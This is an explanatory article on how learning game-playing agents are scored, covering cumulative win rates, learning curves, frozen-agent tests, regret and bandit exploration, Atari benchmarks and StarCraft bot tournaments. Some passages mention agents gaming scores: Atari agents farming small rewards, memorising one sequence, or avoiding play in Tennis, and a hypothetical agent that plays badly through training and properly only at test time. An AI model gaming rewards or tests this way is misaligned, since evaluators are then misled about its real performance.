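# Scoring Game-Playing Agents That Learn: Win Rates, Learning Curves and Whether Early Losses Count

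## How a learning agent plays, improves and gets a score

A game-playing agent is a program that observes a game, chooses actions and receives a result. A learning agent also changes how it plays in response to its results, and it usually starts out badly. Suppose a program learning tic-tac-toe wins 20 of its first 100 games against a mediocre opponent and, about 10,000 games later, wins 90 out of 100 against the same opponent. The 90% win rate describes how the program plays now. Its win rate over all its games is lower because it includes the early losses. Both figures are correct, so anyone who reports a score has to decide which games to count, and readers need to know which ones were included.

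### Learning in one small game

An episode is one complete play of tic-tac-toe, from the empty board to a win, loss or draw. Researchers also call it a game or playthrough. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose moves at a given time. In tic-tac-toe, a policy can use a table that lists every position with an estimate of the chance of winning from it. The agent looks up the position each possible move would produce and chooses the move with the highest estimate. Before the first game, the table contains 1 for positions already won, 0 for positions lost or drawn, and an initial guess of 0.5 for all others.

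Learning consists of correcting the table. After a move, the program shifts the estimate for the position it left a little way towards the estimate for the position it reached:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (next estimate − old estimate)

Here α is a small number, say 0.1, that sets the size of the correction. When a position with an estimate of 0.5 leads straight to a win, its estimate rises to 0.55, and a second such win raises it to 0.595. The estimates for positions one move earlier then start to rise too, because those positions now lead to one with an estimate above 0.5. After thousands of games, the corrections have spread back from the endings to the openings. By then the policy differs from the one that lost the early games, although people still call it the same agent.

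An agent that always takes the highest-rated move may lose once or twice after a good opening, through bad luck, and never play that opening again. Programmers therefore make it explore, which means trying moves that may be worse now to learn something useful later. Picking a random square on one move in ten would be enough. The agent loses more games with these random moves than it would using the same table without them.

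Large systems also choose moves differently in training and in testing. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. It chooses moves through a search that tries out continuations and counts its visits to each candidate move. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero picked training moves at random in proportion to those counts, with extra noise in the search, but always took the most-visited move in testing.

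That is one reason to separate training games, in which the agent may still learn, from evaluation games, which researchers run to measure it. Researchers could pause the tic-tac-toe program after 5,000 games, save a copy of the table, switch off the copy's corrections and random moves, and let it play 100 games. The saved copy is a checkpoint, and an agent that plays with its learning switched off is a frozen agent. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess, but its result against Stockfish, the program that had won the 2016 engine championship, comes from a 100-game match in which it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

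Training games can use a different set-up from the test games. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which each player tries to capture the other's base on a partly hidden map. A program that moves at random rarely finds the enemy base, so Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, began training with the bases only 2 to 6 steps apart and increased the distance in stages to between 17 and 28. Before each increase, the agent had to win at least 60% of 512 evaluation games against an opponent that moved at random. After training, they put one checkpoint on the game's public ladder for two months, where it won 946 of 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%. Adding the training games to that figure would mix in thousands of games that human players would not consider normal Generals.io.

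Freezing an agent can also put it at a disadvantage. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) tested Ataraxos, their program for the board game Stratego, in 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history. They told Niemeijer that the program would not adapt to his play, and spread the games over three weeks so that he had time to look for weaknesses. Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4, a score of 85% if a draw counts as half a win. A frozen agent can still run a search before each move, as Ataraxos does to refine its policy for the decision at hand.

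### Two ways of learning from play

A table is enough for tic-tac-toe, which has a few thousand positions. Stratego has more than 10^33 possible arrangements of pieces. For games of that size, researchers replace the table with a neural network, a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move. Training changes the weights to make moves that led to good results more likely. In this method, called reinforcement learning, nobody shows the agent the correct move, and it receives only a reward. The Generals.io agent has about 15 million weights, and its entire reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

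Learning from so little information usually takes thousands to millions of games. Many of these agents learn through self-play, in which the same network plays both sides. Every decisive game then adds one win and one loss to the training record, which stays even however strong the agent becomes. A useful win rate therefore has to come from games outside self-play.

Agents built on language models learn differently. A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text. It can play a game through a harness, which is software that gives it a description of the situation and carries out the action it names. The harness can also let the model keep notes and carry information from one game to the next. After losing at tic-tac-toe, such an agent might write down that its opponent overlooks diagonal threats, and the harness would include that note in the model's input when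 the next game starts. The agent's policy changes because the model is working from different text, even though its weights stay fixed.

*EvoTest* (2025) introduced a test in which an agent plays one text adventure for several episodes in a row, updates itself after each, and gets a separate score for every episode. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use 20 text games of their own design and allow only five episodes per game, or ten for the hardest. They compare several harnesses that differ in what they carry over between episodes. One puts the complete record of earlier episodes into the prompt, another has the model write short lessons, and a third erases everything as a control.

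A language-model agent's weights never change during the test, but the agent still learns through its notes. Saving a checkpoint of the agent therefore means saving its notes, and freezing the agent means locking them. Luck also affects the win rate more when there are few games. In a record of ten games, one lucky win raises the win rate by ten percentage points, while in AlphaZero's much longer training record the change would be too small to notice.

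### Why researchers use games

Games such as tic-tac-toe have clear results, because the rules settle who won and no judge has to decide. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which introduced a platform for matches between language models in August 2025, gives this as a main reason for using games, along with the way difficulty rises with the strength of the opponent. Researchers can also repeat a game under identical conditions as often as they like, and they can compare machines with people, who play games too. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI GameStore* that this comparison should give people and machines the same amount of play. They gave 106 people two minutes on each of ten games, and gave the models two minutes of game time as well.

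The research organisation Epoch AI uses a board game as a proxy for learning on the job, since both involve working something out from scratch. In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), language-model agents play Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI chose an obscure game so that models would not know it from training, and one with little spatial reasoning so that weak vision would not explain a poor score. The proxy is a reasonable guess, but Epoch AI does not test whether agents that improve at the game also improve at jobs. The finding in the title is already out of date, as newer models do get better with practice.

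A score in one game is narrow evidence of an agent's ability. Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero for each of their three games, so the network that beat Stockfish had never learned Go. Language models are also difficult to assess because they may have read about a game before playing it, and so may play well from memory. Li and colleagues address this by inventing games with rules that contradict common sense. In one game, a player earns promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, and hard work does not help.

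Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, also warn that in some Atari games an agent can maximise its score by repeatedly collecting small rewards while ignoring what a human player would consider the goal. Results are repeatable if a game always starts in the same state and responds in the same way, but they note that an agent can then do well by memorising one good sequence of actions.

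Earthborne Rangers is a milder case. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra made a large jump in score with the help of a single card that bypasses much of the game's strategy. The best human player in Epoch AI's study had used the card too. Using it was legitimate, and the result is strong if the aim is to see who can score most. But Epoch AI wanted to measure broader learning, and the card interfered with that, so its *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* now bans the card.

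### The Arcade Learning Environment

Much of the practice of scoring learning agents developed through work on Atari games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced software that connects a learning program to an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The agent receives the screen image and chooses among 18 joystick actions, and its reward is usually the change in the game's score. In the paper's benchmark, the agent acted 12 times per second, and an episode ran from the reset until the game ended or five minutes had passed. A time limit is necessary because in Tennis, for instance, an agent could make a game last forever by never serving.

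"The Arcade Learning Environment" tuned its learning methods on five games and then tested them on 50 others. On each game, an agent played 5,000 training episodes, followed by 500 evaluation episodes in which it learned nothing. Its score was the average over those 500 episodes, averaged again over 30 repetitions of the whole procedure. Each method therefore played 150,000 training episodes per game, none of which counted towards its reported score. Later researchers changed or criticised parts of this protocol, but the practice of separating learning from measurement goes back to this first benchmark.

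In Seaquest, a submarine game, the best learning method tested averaged 665 points. An agent that pressed buttons at random got 108, and a person who had never played Atari games averaged 156 over five episodes. The trained agent outscored the beginner, but it had played a thousand times as many episodes, so the comparison doesn't show that it learns better than a person does. In 15 of the 55 games, the learning agents failed to beat very simple baselines. One of these was Tennis, where the best policy was to do nothing, because an agent could avoid losing points by not playing.

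Atari agents have since improved so much that many researchers consider the benchmark saturated, meaning that scores have little room left to improve. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) accepts that performance gains are now hard to find on Atari but argues that the games are still useful for studying how agents learn.

### What a reader may want from a score

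Readers often want to know how well the agent plays now. The tic-tac-toe program's current score is 90 wins in 100 games, and the 500 evaluation episodes on Atari also measure current play. Early losses don't count toward this score because the agent no longer uses the policy that produced them.

Someone who plans to train an agent on a new game will care more about how fast the agent learned. A learning curve shows this by plotting performance against the amount of experience. Researchers call an agent sample-efficient if it needs little experience to reach a given level. Atari research has moved toward testing sample efficiency. The usual training length was once 200 million screen frames, about 38 days of continuous play, but a later version of the test allows just under two hours. Castro notes that some agents exceed human scores even within that limit.

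Agents can rank differently on skill and on improvement. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score over all episodes, 61.0 against 51.1 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. Qwen improved more from its first episodes to its last, gaining 25.2 points against Claude's 23.0. A weak start lowers an agent's average but leaves more room for improvement.

A score can also account for how many games an agent loses while learning. Two tic-tac-toe programs might both reach a 90% win rate at game 10,000, one after 2,000 defeats and the other after 6,000. Neither their current win rate nor the number of games they needed shows this difference. It hardly matters in a simulator, and Epoch AI tells its agents that all playthroughs except the last two are free for exploration and learning. It matters a lot when the early games have real opponents or real stakes, and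 a test of the frozen agent leaves those losses out.

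## Counting every game from the first

The simplest way to count early losses is to divide the agent's wins by all the games it has played, which gives its cumulative win rate. Researchers don't have to decide when the agent has finished learning, and they can't raise the score by leaving out a bad stretch. But the cumulative win rate keeps rising long after the agent has stopped improving, so it depends on when the researchers end the run.

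### A worked example

Suppose an agent's chance of winning game number t is

p(t) = 0.80 − 0.70 × exp(−t/200)

The term exp(−t/200) starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as t grows, so the agent's chance of winning starts at 10% and rises towards a final win rate of 80%. Because t is divided by 200, the gap between the current and final win rates shrinks to about 37% of its previous size every 200 games.

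In game t the agent falls short of its final win rate by 0.70 × exp(−t/200). Adding up these shortfalls over T games gives about 0.70 × 200 × (1 − exp(−T/200)), and 0.70 × 200 is 140. Dividing by T and subtracting from 0.80 gives the average over all games:

cumulative win rate ≈ 0.80 − (140/T) × (1 − exp(−T/200))

| Games played | Chance of winning the next game | Cumulative win rate | Wins missed so far |
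|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38% | 25% | 55 |
| 200 | 54% | 36% | 88 |
| 1,000 | 80% | 66% | 139 |
| 2,000 | 80% | 73% | 140 |
| 10,000 | 80% | 79% | 140 |

The last column shows how many games the agent lost because it had not yet reached its final win rate. Nearly all of these losses come in the first 1,000 games, and the total then stays at about 140. Between game 1,000 and game 10,000, the cumulative win rate rises by 13 percentage points, although the agent's chance of winning a game rises by only half a point. That chance comes within one point of 80% at about game 850, but the cumulative win rate does not get that close until game 14,000.

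These are expected values, and results from a real run would vary around them. After 1,000 games, luck typically moves the cumulative win rate by a little over one point, while early losses lower it by 14. Averaging the results of many complete runs would reduce the effect of luck, but not the 14-point drop from early losses.

Once the agent has stopped improving, the formula becomes very simple:

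cumulative win rate ≈ final win rate − learning cost / games played

The score therefore combines three quantities, and very different agents can have the same score. After 1,000 games, a program that never learns and wins 66% of its games from the start has the same score as the agent in the example. So does a slower learner that also starts at 10% but climbs towards 90%, with 310 in place of 200 in the formula. After 200 games, the program that never learns leads with 66%, against 36% for the original agent and 31% for the slower learner. After 10,000 games, the slower learner leads with 88% and the program that never learns is last.

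A reader can work out both the final win rate and the number of wins lost during learning from the win counts at two points in the run, but not from a single percentage for the whole run. The agent in the example has about 661 wins after 1,000 games and 1,460 after 2,000. It won 799 of the second thousand, so its final win rate is about 80%. At that rate it would have won 1,600 of the 2,000 games, about 140 more than it did while it was still learning for part of the run. The calculation works only if the agent had stopped improving by the first count and its opponents stayed the same.

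For some learning curves, the number of wins missed while learning keeps growing with the length of the run. If the chance of winning were 0.80 − 0.70/√t, the agent would again start at 10% but approach 80% much more slowly. Compared with an agent that won 80% of its games from the start, it would have missed about 140 wins after 10,000 games and about 1,400 after a million. Its cumulative win rate would still approach 80%, since 1,400 wins in a million games make little difference, but a report of the number of missed wins would have to include the length of the run.

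### Regret and the area under the learning curve

Learning cost compares an agent with its own final level. Theorists more often use regret, which is how much more total reward the agent would have earned by playing the best available policy from the start. If no policy can win more than 80% of games, the agent in the example has a regret of 140 wins, the same as its learning cost. If some policy could have won 95%, the agent misses another 0.15 wins per game, and its regret after 10,000 games is 1,640 and still growing. An agent that quickly levels off at mediocre play therefore has a low learning cost but a high regret.

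Calculating regret requires knowing how well the best policy would do. That is possible in small artificial problems, but nobody knows the best policy for Stratego. Learning cost is easier to estimate because it needs only the agent's own results.

Both quantities can also be read off a graph. The area under the learning curve up to game T is

A(T) = p(1) + p(2) + … + p(T)

which is the expected number of wins, and A(T)/T is the expected cumulative win rate. The learning cost is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the final win rate. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) scores algorithms in this way, by averaging the returns (the total reward from each episode) over one complete run of training. It adds that the choice of metric depends on the property under study.

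The area under the learning curve equals the agent's actual wins only if the curve shows the training games. If it shows tests of frozen copies of the agent, the area is the number of games the copies would have won, which is usually more than the agent won while learning.

The unit on the horizontal axis also matters. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) list the choice between counting episodes and counting steps among the decisions that can make a reinforcement learning result insightful or misleading. If an agent loses its first 100 games in 10 moves each and then plays 100 better games of 50 moves each, the early losses make up half of the games but only a sixth of the moves. An average over moves would therefore give them much less weight than an average over games.

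### Performance during learning and after it

De Jong (1975), in *An Analysis of the Behavior of a Class of Genetic Adaptive Systems*, used two measures to score programs that search for good solutions by imitating heredity and evolution. On-line performance counts every response the program gives, while off-line performance counts only responses that improve on what came before. If a program tries five settings for a machine and they score 5, 3, 8, 6 and 9, its on-line average is 6.2, while an off-line measure would use only the 5, the 8 and the 9.

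De Jong ties the choice to how people will use the program. On-line performance suits a program that adjusts a machine while it is running, because each bad setting does damage. Off-line performance suits cases where engineers can test settings separately and install only a good one. Today's researchers use the words a little differently. Patterson and colleagues ask whether to measure performance online or "offline with test trials", meaning evaluation games. De Jong's reasoning still applies to that choice.

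Researchers who study data streams have the same problem. A spam filter, for example, receives an endless series of emails, and both the emails and the filter change over time. In prequential evaluation (short for "predictive sequential"), the filter classifies each new email, the researchers record whether it was right, and then the filter learns from the correct answer. This order ensures that the filter gets no credit for remembering an email it has already seen. Counting every game has the same advantage, since an agent plays each game before it can learn from the result.

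The basic prequential error is the number of mistakes so far divided by the number of items so far. Suppose the filter misclassifies 30 of its first 100 emails and 5 in every 100 after that. Its prequential error is 7.5% after 1,000 emails and 5.25% after 10,000, although its error rate has been 5% since the first 100. If the stream stays the same and the learner keeps approaching the lowest achievable error, the prequential error will eventually approach it too.

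Real streams may not stay the same that long. If spammers changed their methods after email 10,000 and the filter's error rate jumped to 20%, the average error rate over all emails would be only 6.6% after another 1,000 emails. Stream researchers therefore often average over recent items only, or give older items less weight.

### What happens to exploration

A scoring rule also influences what kind of agent people build. Suppose an agent can open a game in three ways, with true win rates of 60%, 50% and 40%, and doesn't know which is which. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. Each option, or arm, has an unknown average reward, and the agent can learn about it only by trying it.

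Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, distinguish two ways to score an agent in this situation. Cumulative regret adds up the shortfall from every round, while simple regret looks only at the arm the agent recommends at the end:

cumulative regret = sum over all rounds of (average of the best arm − average of the arm tried)

simple regret = average of the best arm − average of the recommended arm

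An agent that tries each opening 1,000 times should win about half of its 3,000 games. Its cumulative regret is 300 wins, 100 from the second-best opening and 200 from the worst. But it will almost certainly recommend the best opening. Bubeck and colleagues prove a bound for this method that puts its expected simple regret below a thousandth of a percentage point.

Someone who wanted a high cumulative win rate would never play like that. A standard alternative is the UCB ("upper confidence bound") family of algorithms. UCB takes each arm's average so far, adds a bonus that is larger for arms it has tried less, and plays the arm with the highest total. It soon concentrates on the arms that look best. Both the number of times it tries a poor arm and its cumulative regret grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, the slowest growth possible.

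The main theorem of Bubeck and colleagues shows that this efficiency has a price. Suppose a strategy guarantees, on every problem, that its expected cumulative regret after n rounds stays below a constant times some function ε(n). Then for any set of arms there is an order in which its expected simple regret is at least

(Δ/2) × exp(−D × ε(n))

Here Δ is the gap between the best arm and the next best, and D is a constant that depends on the problem. The theorem covers three or more arms that pay either 0 or 1, with distinct averages below 1. It holds whatever rule the agent uses to choose its final recommendation. A smaller ε(n) makes the expression larger, so a better guarantee on cumulative regret puts a tighter limit on how good the final recommendation can be.

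For UCB, ε(n) is the logarithm of n, and the lower limit on simple regret shrinks only as a power of n. If that power is 2, ten times as many games make the limit 100 times smaller. If the agent tries all arms equally, the bound on simple regret shrinks exponentially. In the example with three openings, every 700 or so additional games make it ten times smaller, however many games the agent has already played.

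The proof considers what happens when the best arm loses early by chance. If that arm is an opening with a 60% win rate, it will lose its first ten games in about one run in 10,000. An agent that keeps cumulative regret low must then largely abandon it, because if the opening really were worthless, playing it more would mean fewer wins. But the agent can't find out whether the opening is worthless or just unlucky without playing it more. An agent that tries every opening equally often keeps playing this one and learns that it is good.

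This matters less in practice than the theorem may suggest, because the theorem describes what happens when n is very large. In simulations by Bubeck and colleagues with 20 arms, each repeated 10,000 times, UCB led to better recommendations than equal trials at moderate lengths. Equal trials give the best arm only a twentieth of the rounds, while UCB uses most of its rounds on the few arms that look promising. By the time equal trials should overtake UCB, the simple regret is usually too small to matter and may even be below the computer's numerical precision.

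Low cumulative regret also limits how bad the final choice can be on average. If the agent recommends an arm at random, in proportion to how often it has tried each one, its expected simple regret is its expected cumulative regret divided by n, the number of games. An agent with a regret of 30 wins over 3,000 games can therefore recommend an opening whose win rate is, on average, one percentage point below the best.

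Still, the two goals need different algorithms, according to the survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012). One method it describes for simple regret, Successive Rejects, drops one arm after each phase until a single arm is left, and is not designed to win along the way.

Bubeck and colleagues use medicine and cosmetics to show when each goal makes sense. In a trial for a severe disease, the test subjects are patients who need treatment, so each wrong choice harms someone and cumulative regret is the right measure. A cosmetics company can test several formulas for a cream before it sells any of them, so only the quality of the one it brings to market matters. Their work began with Go programs that simulate many continuations before choosing a move. Simulating a bad move takes as much computing time as simulating a good one, so trying bad moves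 during the search carries no extra penalty.

A bandit problem is much simpler than a full game, where an agent has to learn thousands of connected decisions, but the same conflict has appeared in a test of language-model agents. In *RuneBench*, coding agents play RuneScape, an online role-playing game in which characters gain experience points (XP) by practising skills such as fishing or mining. The agents write short programs that control a character on a copy of the game server, and they can search files of guides and item statistics from the game's wiki.

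The benchmark's developer first scored agents by the total XP they gained in a fixed time, and found that this "punished exploration". Agents often won by picking a simple activity and repeating it with as few breaks as possible. The developer then switched to scoring the highest rate of XP gain in any 15-second window. Winning runs under the new rule used many locations, tricks and methods as the character advanced.

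An invented example shows why the ranking can change. One agent earns 100 XP in every 15-second window from the start. Another explores for 15 minutes, earning nothing, and then makes 180 XP per window. After half an hour the first agent leads by 12,000 XP to 10,800, but after an hour the explorer leads by 32,400 to 24,000. If agents are scored by peak rate, the explorer wins at both points. Here, learning takes up time instead of causing lost games, and a longer run would have been another way to reduce the effect of that time on the score. However, *RuneBench* already has long running times, which its developer describes as the biggest remaining problem. Shorter tasks put models at a disadvantage if they spent many minutes reading the guides first.

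The peak rate has its own weakness, because it measures how fast an agent can gain XP at its best and not how much it gained overall. An agent that finds a good method in the last minute scores the same as one that finds it in the first minute and uses it throughout, and a single unusually good window is enough to set the score. A less drastic solution is to keep the total but exclude practice, as Epoch AI does by leaving the early playthroughs in its board-game test unscored.

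### Tournaments that count every game

The case for counting every game is strongest when a contest should partly reward learning. The 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition had that aim. Whiteson, Tanner and White (2010) explain in *Report on the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition* that the organisers fundamentally redesigned its evaluation to encourage robust learning methods. Scoring only the play after learning would not encourage such methods very well, since a hand-tuned policy could score just as highly.

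The AIIDE StarCraft tournament has published much more detail about learning during a contest. AIIDE is a conference on artificial intelligence in digital entertainment, and StarCraft: Brood War is a real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight. Programs called bots have competed there every year since 2010. Since 2011 every bot has played every other bot repeatedly, and the organisers rank the bots by win percentage over all games.

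The organisers had planned to let the bots store data about their opponents in 2011, but the *Revised Rules* for that year cleared all storage between rounds. This was because the tournament software did not play games in a fixed order, so some bots might have gained information earlier than others. In 2012 the organisers solved this by giving each bot two folders. A bot reads from one folder and writes to the other during a round, and the software copies the new files across only after every pair of bots has played on the current map.

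In the first year of learning, exploration lowered the final rank of UAlbertaBot, a program entered by the tournament's organiser, David Churchill. The bot had three opening strategies and used a UCB formula to choose among them for each opponent. According to Churchill's *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)*, its win rate rose from 60% at the beginning to 68.6% at the end. But two of the strategies were poorly implemented, and the bot eventually learned always to choose the third, an early attack with basic soldiers. It finished third, and Churchill says it would have come second if it had used that attack in every game. For another contest the same year, he removed the learning, kept the attack, and finished second.

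A bot called Aiur came fifth in the 2015 AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition. The competition's report shows its cumulative win rate rising from 63% after round 20 to 73% after round 90, the last. The cumulative rate understates Aiur's improvement because it still includes the early games. To reach 73% overall, Aiur must have won about 76% of its games in the last 70 rounds.

The final order in 2015 also depended on when the games stopped. Each bot played about 1,890 games. The top two finished 13 wins apart, and Overkill and UAlbertaBot, in third and fourth place, finished 10 wins apart. If the tournament had ended after as many games as the year before, both pairs would have finished in the opposite order. Luck may explain some of this, and the organisers call both results statistical ties. But Overkill was learning and UAlbertaBot that year was not, and according to the report, learning gave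 Overkill the few points it needed to overtake UAlbertaBot in the second half.

*StarCraft AI Competitions, Bots and Tournament Manager Software* (Čertický, Churchill and colleagues) plots the cumulative win rates of the top three bots over the 110 rounds of a 2017 tournament. Iron, which did no learning, led until about round 85. It was then passed by ZZZKBot and PurpleWave, which chose their strategies from past results. They finished with 83.1% and 82.5% against Iron's 81.5%, but Iron would have won if the tournament had ended after 80 rounds.

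Although Iron itself did not change, its win rate also fell slowly during the event, probably because its opponents were learning how to beat it. *AIIDE 2023*, a blog post about that year's learning curves, describes the same effect in three bots, including the overall winner, Stardust. The worked example at the start of this section assumes that only the agent changes, which is not true in a tournament of learning bots. A falling cumulative win rate there may mean that the opponents are improving faster than the agent.

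InfestedArtosis finished last in the 2023 event but gained 3.1 percentage points after round 100, more than any other bot. Its method was very simple. It chose its opening, its mix of units and whether to build fixed defences from short menus, and learned about each choice separately. It would be no use to someone looking for a strong opponent, but its record would interest a researcher studying learning over a long series of games.

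A tournament that counts every game can still leave out games a bot played in training. The *2023 Rules* of a sister contest, which adopted AIIDE's system of folders, require each bot's learning folders to be empty at the start, but let programmers supply data from earlier training in a separate folder. A bot may therefore have played thousands of games before its first counted one. Its score includes losses while adapting to these particular opponents, but not losses while learning StarCraft beforehand.

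The expected number of games also affects how a bot should play. After the 2015 tournament, the organisers held short matches between the best bots and Djem5, a strong human player. In their report, they called these matches a little unfair to the bots, which might try risky strategies because their programmers had designed them for thousands of games. Losing one game to an experiment matters far more in a best-of-five match than in a series of 1,890 games. In one match, the organisers also forgot to copy over what the top bot, tscmoo, had learned in the first game, and it tried the same losing strategy in the second.

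Other contests give agents time to learn before the count begins. The *General Rules* of the microRTS competition, which uses a simplified strategy game, allow every agent one hour with each new map before it plays there. During that hour, the agent can run simulations and save its findings, so it doesn't use up any games on learning. In later games it can read those findings but can't add to them.

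A modified version of the *Tournament Manager Software for StarCraft AI Competitions* lets organisers switch off learning between rounds. They could run the same bots with this learning on and then off to see how much of the ranking depends on learning during the event.

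## Averages over recent games and tests of a frozen agent

Early losses count toward a cumulative win rate for the whole run. Researchers who want to know how well an agent plays now can average only its most recent training games or test a frozen copy. Averaging recent games requires no extra games, but the results include exploratory moves and come from slightly different versions of the agent. Testing a frozen copy measures a single policy but requires additional games.

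### Four scores for the same Atari run

By 2017, researchers were scoring Atari agents in so many ways that readers often couldn't compare two papers directly. Machado and colleagues went through three common methods and proposed a fourth. An invented example shows how far apart the results can be. Suppose two agents train for ten equal periods and average these points per game:

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
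|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 2 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Agent B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Agent A learns fast and then gets worse, while agent B learns slowly and keeps what it has learned. Leaving aside luck and exploratory moves, the four methods give these scores:

| Method | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Test after training | 2 | 5 |
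| Test of the best version | 10 | 5 |
| Area under the learning curve, as an average | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| Average of the last training games | 2 | 5 |

The first Atari benchmark tested agents after training. Only the final policy affects this score, so it doesn't matter how long the agent took to learn. Machado and colleagues point out that an agent could spend all of training exploring and playing badly, then start playing properly only when the test begins. They consider this kind of exploration an interesting problem, but they expect a reinforcement learning agent to improve during training.

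Many researchers instead test the best version from training, following the 2015 work of Mnih and colleagues on DQN (Deep Q-Network), the first program to reach human-level scores on a large share of Atari games. Mnih and colleagues tested DQN regularly during training, then ran a final test on the version that had done best. With this method, an agent that plays well at only one point in training can still get a high score, even if it gets worse afterwards. Picking the highest of many noisy results also overestimates the agent's skill on average, unless researchers score the chosen version on new games.

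In 2015, Stadie, Levine and Abbeel proposed scoring Atari agents by the area under the learning curve. An agent must play well for a long time to score high, so a brief peak counts for little. But good games count equally whenever they happen, so agent A beats agent B even though A collapses.

Something similar happened in Centipede, a shooting game. Machado and colleagues compared DQN with Sarsa(λ) + Blob-PROST, which uses hand-designed descriptions of the screen instead of a deep neural network. Blob-PROST reached a high score early, then became unstable, and its score collapsed. DQN's best score was much lower, but its performance stayed fairly steady. Blob-PROST looks much better than DQN when measured by the area under the curve, and a test of each method's best version would not show the collapse.

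Their own proposal is to average the last k training games at the end of the run, and ideally at earlier points too:

recent-game average after game T = (score in game T − k + 1 + … + score in game T) / k

Machado and colleagues averaged the agent's scores over the last 100 games before it reached 10, 50, 100 and 200 million screen frames. To score well, an agent has to play well while it is still learning and exploring, and a collapse that lasts until the next measurement point will lower its score. Researchers also don't need to run separate tests. The four averages can still miss a peak or a collapse that falls between two points, which is one reason they also published their full learning curves.

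Scores from several points in training also show how much a ranking depends on the length of training. In Beam Rider, a space shooter, Blob-PROST led DQN 1,149 points to 694 after 10 million frames. After 50 million, DQN led 4,552 to 1,851. DQN was ahead in fewer than 20% of all 60 games at 10 million frames, but the two methods were about equal at 100 million.

Blob-PROST had its highest average score at the last of the four measurement points in 50 of the 60 games, and DQN did in 35. Blob-PROST's score fell between 100 and 200 million frames in 10% of the games, and the fall was statistically significant in three, including Centipede. DQN had no statistically significant falls, but with only five runs per game, Machado and colleagues may have missed some. In Asterix, DQN's average dropped from 3,423 to 2,867, but the standard deviation across runs rose from 214 to 1,355, so the drop could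 easily be luck.

Whether a collapse matters depends on what people want the agent for, as with De Jong's choice between on-line and off-line performance. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) reason similarly about simulators in *Position*. Researchers who want the best possible policy for a simulator can save a copy at the peak and ignore what follows. For those who use the simulator to study how an agent would learn while doing a real job, a decline is a failure. *Position* also allows for cases in between, such as a factory robot that an engineer supervises until it works properly. In such cases it can be reasonable to count only the second half of learning, which amounts to a recent-game average with a very long window.

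### How many games to average

An average over only a few recent games is noisy, while an average over many includes games from when the agent was weaker. In the worked example, the agent's chance of winning has reached 79.5% by game 1,000. The table shows its expected average over the most recent games at that point and the standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to luck.

| Games in the average | Expected average | Standard error |
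|---|---|---|
| Last 20 | 79.5% | 9 points |
| Last 100 | 79.4% | 4 points |
| Last 500 | 77.9% | 1.9 points |
| All 1,000 | 66.1% | 1.4 points |

The average over all 1,000 games has the smallest standard error, but it estimates the wrong quantity. The win rate over the last 100 games is nearly right on average, but any single result could easily be off by 4 percentage points. If two agents won 79% and 73% of their last 100 games, the 6-point difference would be no larger than its standard error.

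Of these four windows, 500 games comes closest to the current win rate when both kinds of error are included. But the best window depends on when the win rate is measured and on the shape of the curve, which researchers don't know in advance. At game 200, for example, the agent is still improving quickly, so its last 100 games average only 47% even though its current chance of winning is 54%. A recent-game average roughly describes the agent as it was half a window earlier, in this case at game 150. If the agent were getting worse, the same delay would make it look better than it is.

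A frozen agent avoids this trade-off because its policy doesn't change during the test. Researchers could save the agent at game 1,000 and play 2,000 test games with that copy. The average would have a standard error of 0.9 points and include no old games. In a simulator, this takes only computing time. An agent that learns on a real machine would have to stop learning for each test, and Vandergrift and colleagues argue that the test runs should then count as part of its experience.

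Tests are often much smaller than that. Stable-Baselines3's *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks*, the advice page of a widely used software library, recommends 5 to 20 games per test. For an agent that wins 80% of its games, the standard error would be 18 percentage points with 5 games and 9 with 20. A single test of this size therefore gives a poor estimate of the win rate, though a series of them can show a trend.

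The meaning of "the last 100 games" also depends on what the software counts as a game. Mnih and colleagues ended a training episode whenever DQN lost a life, although their test episodes ran until the game was over. Castro notes that two popular libraries still end training episodes at each lost life by default and two others don't. If a player has three lives and the software records a score for each life, the last 100 training episodes cover about 33 full games, and the average score is about a third of the average for full games. Machado and colleagues recommend ending episodes only when the game is over.

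### How practice has moved since 2017

Atari researchers have adopted part of the 2017 proposal. According to Castro, they usually report the average total reward per episode throughout training. They have largely settled on rescaling each score against a human tester's and combining the results over many games and repeated runs.

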